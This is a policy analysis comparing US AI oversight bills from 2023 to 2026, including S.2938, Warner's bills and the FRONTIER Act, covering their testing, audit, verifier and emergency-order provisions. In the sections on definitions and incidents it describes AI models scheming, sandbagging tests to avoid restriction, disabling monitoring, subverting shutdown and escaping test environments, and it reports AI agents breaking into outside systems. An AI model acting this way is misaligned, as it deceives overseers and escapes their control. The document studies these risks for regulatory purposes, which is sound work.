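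The sponsors give their reason in the bill's section on purposes, which says the program should give Congress the data it needs to base later regulation on "empirical testing." There was no agreed pass mark in 2025. Witnesses at Blumenthal's 2023 hearings had suggested three different ones, and a number that Congress picked without evidence could have been far too strict or far too lenient. Under S.2938, the government would test models first, and Congress would decide afterwards what to require. The drawback is that a dangerous model could reach the market in the meantime, even if the government already had a classified description of the danger.

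The bill's text contains neither safety criteria nor an approval requirement, though several accounts said otherwise. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on release until a model meets "the bill's required safety criteria," and Reason wrote of testing "and approval."

Reason reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." That was legally inaccurate, because the bill gave no official the power to refuse a model for being dangerous.

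In practice he may have had a point, because the bill does not define taking part in the program. A company could argue that it takes part by enrolling and supplying documents, since the program only has to "offer" testing. Officials could answer that a company has not taken part until its model has been through every test. The company would then have to wait, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. The Romney group's bill gave officials 95 days to refuse a model, after which the company could release it. Under S.2938, an understaffed department could delay a model for a year without finding anything wrong with it.

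A hostile secretary could deliberately delay a model by repeatedly asking for more material. The material has to be "necessary to carry out the program," and a court could enforce that limit, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. The bill would thus make it fairly easy for the government to delay any model, while giving it no lawful way to stop a dangerous one. Defining what counts as taking part in the program and setting a deadline for the tests would fix much of this, and each would need no more than a sentence or two.

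### A refund error and a model that hides what it can do

The bill's definition of adverse AI incidents includes loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary of the United States turns a system into a weapon, as well as attempts to bring these about. The list is much broader than the Romney group's five weapons and cyber risks. It includes models that cause harm on their own, a danger MIRI wanted that group to add in 2024.

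The bill is less clear about the Romney group's main fear. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, only "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or "another adversary of the United States Government." A person acting alone who poisons others over a personal grudge may not fit any of these categories.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system does any of seven things, including behaving contrary to its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, operating beyond its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The last of the seven is a catch-all for behaving unpredictably in a way "harmful to humanity."

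An airline's booking assistant might have a rule against refunding more than $200 without a manager, but pay a customer $2,000 because of an error in its currency conversion code. Programmers would call this a bug, but it is also a loss-of-control scenario under the bill's definition because the assistant broke a rule set by its operators. The airline's lawyers could argue that the words "otherwise" and "harmful to humanity" in the last item of the definition imply serious harm throughout the list. That reading is arguable, but the other six items do not mention harm.

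The bill's broad definition of loss of control would not block any company's release at first, but it would make the test data less useful. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in one task out of 1,000, and the testers give it 10,000 tasks. The probability of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. Nearly every model would be almost certain to have a loss of control, and Congress would learn nothing from that figure unless officials also graded the incidents by severity. If a later Congress turned the program into a licensing requirement and kept the definition, officials could find grounds to refuse almost any model.

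The definition of scheming is much better. It covers behavior by a system "to deceive human designers or operators," including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. The refund error is not scheming, because it was not meant to deceive anyone.

If a model works out during a chemistry test that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, and gives wrong answers on purpose, this is scheming under the bill because the model is hiding what it can do. It is also a loss-of-control scenario, because the model is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. A failed attempt to switch off the monitoring software would also count.

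A model that conceals an ability is hard to distinguish from one that lacks it, because their scores look the same. Testers could compare how the model performs when it appears to be under observation and when it does not, train it further to see whether the missing ability appears, or look for signs of the correct answer in its internal activity. The last two methods generally require the model's weights, which the secretary could demand.

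The bill also counts "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident. The mention of labor markets reflects the worry about job losses that Blumenthal voiced in 2023, and Hawley presented the bill as a way to protect workers. But a red team in a classified laboratory can't measure a model's effect on employment, which depends mostly on how thousands of employers use it.

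### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. If the department took the full 90 days to set up its program, it would have 270 days left to hire testers, build classified tests, examine the models and write the recommendation.

The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and suggest whether a new agency or an office of an existing one should do the work. It would also outline continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which the Romney group had mostly dropped from its bill. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

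The department would also advise Congress on superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, match or exceed human abilities in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The threshold is lower than the name suggests, since AI that only matches human abilities could qualify. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures."

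*Reason* called the nationalization provision ominous. The bill would not let the government take over any company without another act of Congress. MIRI's technical governance team, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), took the mention of nationalization as evidence that the sponsors were serious about the subject. The provision could still make testing harder. Companies would have good reason to supply as little as the law allowed, because they would be handing their most valuable property to the department that had to draft options for nationalizing them.

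The bill does not authorize any money, so the department would have to take funds from its other work or ask for them in the annual spending bills. Running a frontier model through thousands of tests takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff. Without enough money, the department would have to run shallow tests or make developers wait a long time, and the waits would delay releases if it required models to finish testing first.

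### Why the Energy Department

Neither senator's statement at the introduction explained why they chose the Energy Department. The best case for it was in an earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced on July 10, 2024. According to the bill, the department's 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department also runs classified and unclassified supercomputers to maintain the nuclear stockpile, and it owns the best data in the world on nuclear weapons.

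Some of the tests require classified weapons data, and a civilian standards agency such as NIST would have to borrow staff cleared to see it.

The 2024 bill would have set up a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Officials would have sorted the risks by what AI systems can do. The list included weapons, malware and classified information, as well as the ability to deceive a human operator and to act autonomously against human intentions. The last two resemble the scheming and loss-of-control risks in S.2938, so before Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill, lawmakers had proposed that the Energy Department study them.

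But the 2024 bill was mainly about using AI for science and defense. As AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) notes, it applied mostly to the government, and it did not require any company to submit a model for testing. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for work including at least eight research centers and 500 new researchers, but it expired with that Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the department power over developers but does not include this funding.

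There are good reasons to put the testing program outside the Energy Department. In April 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* criticized the program, which Senator Marsha Blackburn had by then copied into a larger draft. CAISI, the AI center at NIST, already worked with the leading developers and the national laboratories, so the foundation saw no need for a duplicate at Energy. It also thought that the creation of CAISI had settled the debate over mandatory testing in favor of voluntary agreements. That was true of the executive branch's position in 2025, but Congress had not voted on the question, and the commerce secretary's power to create a voluntary center includes the power to change its terms.

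The foundation's stronger argument was that each extra copy of a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them from. Intruders broke into the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

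Companies are vulnerable too, as the foundation admitted, and the department could keep the weights on its classified systems, which are more isolated than the business networks breached in 2020. The bill does not require the secretary to take a copy, so officials could test a model on the company's own computers and ask for the weights only when they had to. But the bill does not require this approach, and it sets no security rules for what the department receives.

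Representative Lori Trahan had a different objection to this kind of arrangement. She said in September 2026 that her own bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Classified testing can address more dangerous questions, but outsiders cannot check the results.

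### Supporters who wanted more, and critics who wanted less

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, was among the first to praise the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support" for rules to protect the public, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the group. Congress had spent much of that year debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put innovation ahead of guardrails.

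MIRI also backed the bill, partly because it would set a precedent for placing a burden on AI development, even a small one. But MIRI saw gaps in the bill, which would not require the plan for permanent oversight to address superintelligence built abroad, or require developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it in-house.

The bill goes a little further on the second point than MIRI acknowledged. The duty to hand over material applies from the start of a training run, whether or not the developer ever releases the model, and breaking that duty is punishable by itself. The secretary could ask for the weights of an in-house model but might not know the model exists, because the bill does not require anyone to announce a training run. MIRI's practical conclusion therefore holds, though a simple notice requirement would remove most of the problem.

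At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, recommended going further and requiring evaluators to work inside the companies during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His proposal would find problems earlier than a program that acts only after the secretary asks a question.

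The free-market critics were more worried about the burden on developers. Reason argued that Hawley's two bills would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products while the United States was trying to stay ahead in AI, and that his concern about jobs was overblown. For S.2938, the objection about money is weak, since the compute threshold exempts nearly every developer that couldn't afford the paperwork, but the objection about time is stronger because of the missing deadline.

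OpenAI avoided taking a position on the bill. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September 2026 hearing. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company would work with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but did not name a bill. A company could support such legislation and still oppose handing over its model weights.

### More than a year in committee

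The parliamentarian referred S.2938 to the Commerce Committee, although the program would be in the Energy Department. Neither sponsor sat on that committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had blocked their Section 230 bill in 2023. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the referral as the latest action. The committee appears never to have held a hearing or markup on the bill, and nobody appears to have introduced a companion bill in the House.

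The bill's text came closer to advancing as part of a larger proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who did sit on the Commerce Committee, included the program in a December 2025 summary of a national AI law. She released the full draft, which she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on March 18, 2026, after working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists the Energy program as one of 17 titles, with the same duty to take part and the same ban on release. Another title would write CAISI into law, so the government would have a voluntary testing center in one department and a compulsory one in another. The draft does not explain how they would divide the work.

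Putting a small measure in a larger package can give more groups a reason to support it. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsements from record companies, songwriters, children's advocates and AI safety groups. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the Energy Department testing, but most of the others supported the package for its provisions on copyright or child safety. The package also brought new opponents. It would repeal Section 230 and declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is never fair use, which would threaten the business of every large AI developer, so companies that might have tolerated the testing program could not accept the package.

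Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2026, writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S.2938 after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter on September 15. The senators argued that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley was milder in public, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

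The timing was poor because the House was about to leave until after the November elections. Its speaker and the president also opposed new rules. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI measure close to a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on September 16 that the chance of action before the elections was essentially gone.

That same day, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Majority Leader John Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer to ask for more than S.2938 would provide. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. A year earlier the group had welcomed a bill that required testing and left the standards for later, but by September 2026 it wanted Congress to set them up at once.

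On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee that he chaired, although his bill was before the Commerce Committee. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S.2938. Hawley concentrated on a new bill he had announced the day before, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Of the other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting.

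S.2938 was still pending in early December 2026, a month before it would expire. By then, newer bills had chosen a department other than Energy. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals for overseeing frontier models, all of which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let it block a dangerous model.

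## The AI Safety Board bill and the FRONTIER Act, 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would have made developers take part in federal testing without setting a standard for their models to meet. Two proposals in 2026 included standards but differed on who would apply them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, proposed a federal board to oversee frontier models and government access to each one before release. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, judge the largest developers. Their bill would also let the commerce secretary shut a model down in an emergency.

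### Warner's two bills

Warner announced his first bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S.5061), on July 21, 2026. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that the bill would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. AI was a defining issue of Warner's re-election campaign, in a state with many data centers.

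The bill text from Sen. Mark Warner (2026) has an unusual definition of a frontier model, with no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. This would cover a small model trained on genetic sequences, which the Romney group's bill would have missed. But a company could not be sure whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. The phrase "could be modified" is also very broad, because further training can give a model new skills, so a cautious lawyer might advise almost any developer of a capable model to register.

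The bill would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in NIST but have developers send their models to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the NSA would receive a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before the developer introduced it into commerce. A developer that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian office, but its work is secret, and companies with foreign customers might not want to tell them that a US intelligence agency had a copy of the model.

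Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the government access to a model 45 days before release and meet enforceable standards. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

Testers need the longer review period to try attacks that the developer did not think of, and 21 days is very short for testing a model that can work on its own for long periods. The company would lose less than 45 days of sales if it could do its own final checks and prepare its marketing during the review, but it would lose more if the testers found a problem and the period started again.

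Enforceable standards are the main difference from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The incident reports would also be mandatory, unlike those in Warner's July bill.

### Cruz objects

On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) cites Warner's office for the objection and quotes no explanation from Cruz.

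Warner is unlikely to have expected his AI bill to pass by unanimous consent. Senators normally use that procedure for uncontroversial bills, and passing this one would have created a regulator for some of the world's richest companies without a committee vote or a debate on amendments. But the request put one opponent's name on the public record, which the proposals that expired in committee never did.

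Roll Call reported the following week that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and thought a federal standard had to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." "Independent judges" could have meant outside evaluators who would assess the models, or actual judges who would decide whether the government could block one. Either would take some of the decision away from a board inside a department, the core of Warner's bill.

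Cruz also had a practical reason to object. He chaired the committee responsible for the Commerce Department and was negotiating his own bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Passing Warner's bill would have settled many of the questions they were still arguing about.

Two days after the objection, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. The bill had not become law by early December.

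### From a June draft to a July bill

The House proposal started as part of a much larger package, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in early June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that ranged from AI literacy to international standards. The draft's rules for frontier developers covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations (private bodies that would check developers' safety work). It would also have limited state laws for three years.

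A safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but disliked what its policy director called an "aggressive auditing regime," ArcaMax reported. He feared that the audits and data-sharing rules would put trade secrets at risk.

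On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* lists four more sponsors, for a total of three from each party.

The July text is shorter and in some ways stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The July text would also override less state law. It drops the whistleblower protections, although anyone, including an employee, could confidentially report an incident to the Commerce Department. It also omits the plan to write CAISI into law, which Obernolte was already pursuing in his own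 bill.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had criticized the June draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, she called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. AVERI had its own reasons to be pleased, since the bill would make such audits compulsory, but the new version does contain the changes she praised.

### Three sizes of developer

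The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, but it counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. The model must also be general-purpose. Duties increase with the size of the company, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
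| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report every three months on risks from in-house use; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

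Larger developers also have the duties of smaller ones. Basing duties on size addresses much of the worry about startups raised by the Romney group's bill, since a small firm that adapted a large company's model would never have to pay for an audit.

The revenue test also leaves a gap for well-funded laboratories with no revenue. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it all on training and use the model only for its own research. Unless an affiliated company supplied revenue, the laboratory would not count as a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a place on the register. The public would know least about the in-house work of companies like this. Letting a company qualify on either revenue or spending would close the gap.

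The new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The official must consider improvements in algorithms when setting the threshold, but those improvements would often be a reason to lower it. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop a regulator from extending the law to small companies, but the financial thresholds already protect those companies from the most expensive duties.

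### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

The whole bill concerns "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

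This list combines the Romney group's concern about misuse with MIRI's concern about models that do harm on their own. It leaves out jobs, civil liberties and competition, which S.2938 included. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The bill also addresses a flaw in the Romney group's test, which counted help from smaller AI models as part of the baseline. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model." A developer could defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same instructions, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does.

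Developers would have to report four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Only the second kind requires actual harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, so officials could learn about near misses. Developers would have 72 hours to report, starting when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

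The bill does not define "loss of control." The Hawley–Blumenthal definition was far too broad, but without any definition, each company's lawyers can choose their own. The under secretary can require extra information in the reports, and so could narrow the differences by regulation.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was pushing for a markup in September. The bill as introduced would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a loss of control. It would not have required the company to isolate its test systems beyond what its own safety framework promised.

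### Who checks the developers' promises

An annual audit would check only whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer that fully followed a weak framework would pass. The auditor would get access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

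The licensed verifiers would judge whether the framework is good enough. A very large developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models it uses only in-house. The verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not openly ask for a softer draft before the government saw the report.

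The legal test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Gary Marcus proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023. If a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and puts the chance that it will contribute to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. Regulators weigh drugs this way too, but a drug's benefits and risks fall mostly on the patient who takes it. A frontier model mostly benefits its owners and users, while a disaster could hit anyone. There is also no reliable way to tell a 1 in 100 chance of disaster from a 1 in 10 chance.

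Verifiers would also have an incentive to be lenient, because each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and a strict one could lose a very large customer. Commerce would license only verifiers that were independent of the AI industry. It would revoke a verifier's license if its clients' models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had found the problem and the client had ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

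Victims of a disaster, however, could sue a licensed verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. But under this rule, losing its license would be nearly the only penalty a verifier could face for careless work.

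The first reports might not arrive until about two years after enactment, even if Commerce licensed a verifier on the day it issued the licensing rules. Commerce would have 180 days to write those rules, very large developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verifier, and the first report could take up to six more months. If Commerce licensed no verifiers, the duty to hire one would never begin.

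### A warning without an order

For example, a verifier might find that a very large developer's protections against theft of model weights are inadequate. The developer has 14 days to reply, and says it intends to make half of the recommended changes. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion, and concludes on day 21 that the planned changes are not enough. The under secretary has both documents by day 30.

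The bill does not clearly say what the under secretary could do next. Companies would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or missing a report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The under secretary could order another assessment. If the company had broken its own published framework, the attorney general could sue. The department could also write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and one vague line requires it to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action." A court might read that line as allowing orders to developers, but the line appears in a list of rules about verifiers, so it might not.

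The bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, release or in-house use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Neither the Romney group's bill nor S.2938 would have let an official stop a company from using its own model internally. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

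The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. After receiving the order, the company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both took all the time allowed, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired on day 45. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

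A company could not challenge a provisional order in court, except by claiming that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. After the final order it could go to the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. So a company might lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the secretary was right. Risking that loss was reasonable to stop a disaster, but the procedure gave a great deal of power to a political appointee. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

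The bill defines the emergency more loosely than the word "imminent" suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, so on a literal reading the secretary could stop a model that creates a material risk today, even if nobody expects a disaster for years. The secretary could probably justify acting on the weak protections in the example, but could also decline to act and tell Congress that nothing was imminent.

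Emergency orders would also be the only lawful way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. A president could not use an older law to avoid the hearing and the court. Companies would benefit considerably, because a fixed procedure would replace unpredictable pressure.

The government might still learn about a dangerous model too late, because a developer could publish its report on a new model at the moment of release. A very large company's verifier would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. For other developers, Commerce would depend mainly on incident reports and on the quarterly summaries from large developers, which cover in-house use. An order would bind the developer and those working with it but could not recall published weights, so Warner's 45 days of advance access would be most useful for models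 whose weights are to be published.

### What Trahan proposed without Obernolte

On November 19, Trahan's office released revisions that would move the FRONTIER Act closer to conventional regulation. They would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and allow officials to issue corrective orders.

The July bill would create an under secretary but no office, and it authorizes no money except fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license verifiers and read every incident report, and would in practice need an office with its own staff to do this.

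If the office assigned evaluators to companies, the evaluators would no longer have an incentive to please the customer. This is the change most likely to make their reports honest, because conflict-of-interest rules cannot fully offset the fear of losing a client. But the government would have to know which evaluators were competent, and there may be only a few with the skills to examine a frontier model. A company could also reasonably object if the office sent evaluators who had just finished working for its main rival.

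Corrective orders deal with a company that ignores half of its verifier's advice. Officials could require a specific repair while the danger was still moderate, without waiting for an emergency or claiming that one existed. Companies would rather be ordered to fix a security flaw than have the model suspended, but they would also expect many more corrective orders than suspensions.

Obernolte and the other sponsors have publicly backed only the text they introduced in July, which includes the safety frameworks, the audits, the verifiers that developers choose, and the secretary's emergency power. Trahan's revisions came from her office alone and do not alter H.R. 9925. A committee would have to adopt them as an amendment, or she would have to introduce a new bill. It is unclear how much of the revised plan Obernolte would accept. The assigned evaluators and corrective orders would give officials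 much more discretion, and his party's leaders in the House and the White House opposed new rules.

The Speaker referred H.R. 9925 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee taking the parts in its jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, urged House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have had a markup since then, and the House had not passed it by early December.

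### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

A third plan had the best-placed sponsors, because Thune controlled the floor and Cruz controlled the committee it had to get through. Klobuchar, Thune's partner on the 2023 certification bill, was the senior Democrat in the talks. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess so that he could focus on child safety. By September 10, Gold (2026) was reporting in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

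The negotiators had not published a text, so the best account of the plan is Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, which draws on interviews with aides and a lobbyist. The bill would apply only to the most capable models and would override some state laws. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

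With a duty of care, lawmakers do not have to write a detailed standard in advance. A judge can ask what a careful company would have done with the knowledge available at the time, so the law keeps up with the technology. But companies learn what the duty requires only when a case reaches a court, perhaps years later. The duty works much better if someone can also act before the harm, which is why the power to block releases mattered so much to the plan.

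How much power the government would have was still under discussion, and much depended on who would have to go to court first. If officials needed a judge's order to block a release, the company could sell the model while the case continued. If officials could block it themselves, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. The reports describe companies challenging a decision, which suggests the second arrangement. That would resemble a final order under the FRONTIER Act, though the company might get to court much sooner.

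The negotiators disagreed most about who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to "work with government experts to verify and test models." Maria Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models helped with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. Cruz favored the independent judges he mentioned that fall. He said he aimed to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," a much narrower concern than the autonomous behavior that worried many of his colleagues after the summer's break-ins.

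Only government staff have the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear weapons skills. Private evaluators can hire faster and may be better at detecting deception by AI agents, because several of them specialize in it. But the underlying disagreement between Cruz and Klobuchar was about trust. Using outside evaluators limits a future administration's power over the companies, while government testing makes it harder for the companies to influence the people who examine them.

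Cantwell made her concerns public on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted trouble for the talks but still called the bill the most likely route to a law that year. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. On the morning of Warner's floor request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had both ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," so a markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz, who as chairman had cancelled the July markup, was frustrated by the delay.

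No law had come out of the talks by early December.

### Cantwell's framework and the SAFE AI Act outline

Cantwell's October framework differs from the other plans mainly in when oversight happens. It would have government and outside testers examine a model continuously, while Warner's bill focuses on the weeks before release and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power focuses on the moment of danger. Continuous testing suits systems that developers keep updating, because a model can gain new abilities after its first review, for instance when a company connects it to new tools.

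She also proposed a compromise on who should do the testing. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Developers would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. None of the other four plans is known to list this as a separate kind of incident. The aide thought the framework might become more than one bill.

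The SAFE AI Act outline followed in November. Because it is only an outline, it has no legal definitions or penalties to compare with those in the Warner and FRONTIER bills. A different bill also called the "SAFE AI Act," the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act, which Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced in July, deals with AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Neither Cantwell's framework nor the November outline had become law by early December.

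## What each body would have been able to see

Congress has created none of these bodies, so the table compares what their officials would have known under the duties set out in seven proposals. It leaves out the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, which produced no public text, and Cantwell's framework of October 2026, which includes continuous testing, audits and incident reports but has no legal wording yet. The Warner column describes the bill that Cruz blocked in September 2026. A dash marks a function that a bill's main duties neither include nor rule out.

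| What officials would get | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Thune–Klobuchar (2023) | Cantwell–Young (2024) | Romney group, S.5616 (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal, S.2938 (2025) | Warner (2026) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes | No | No | Data centers only | No | – | Large developers |
| Notice before training | Unclear | No | No | No | No | – | No |
| Reports on chips and data centers | No | No | No | Yes | No | – | No |
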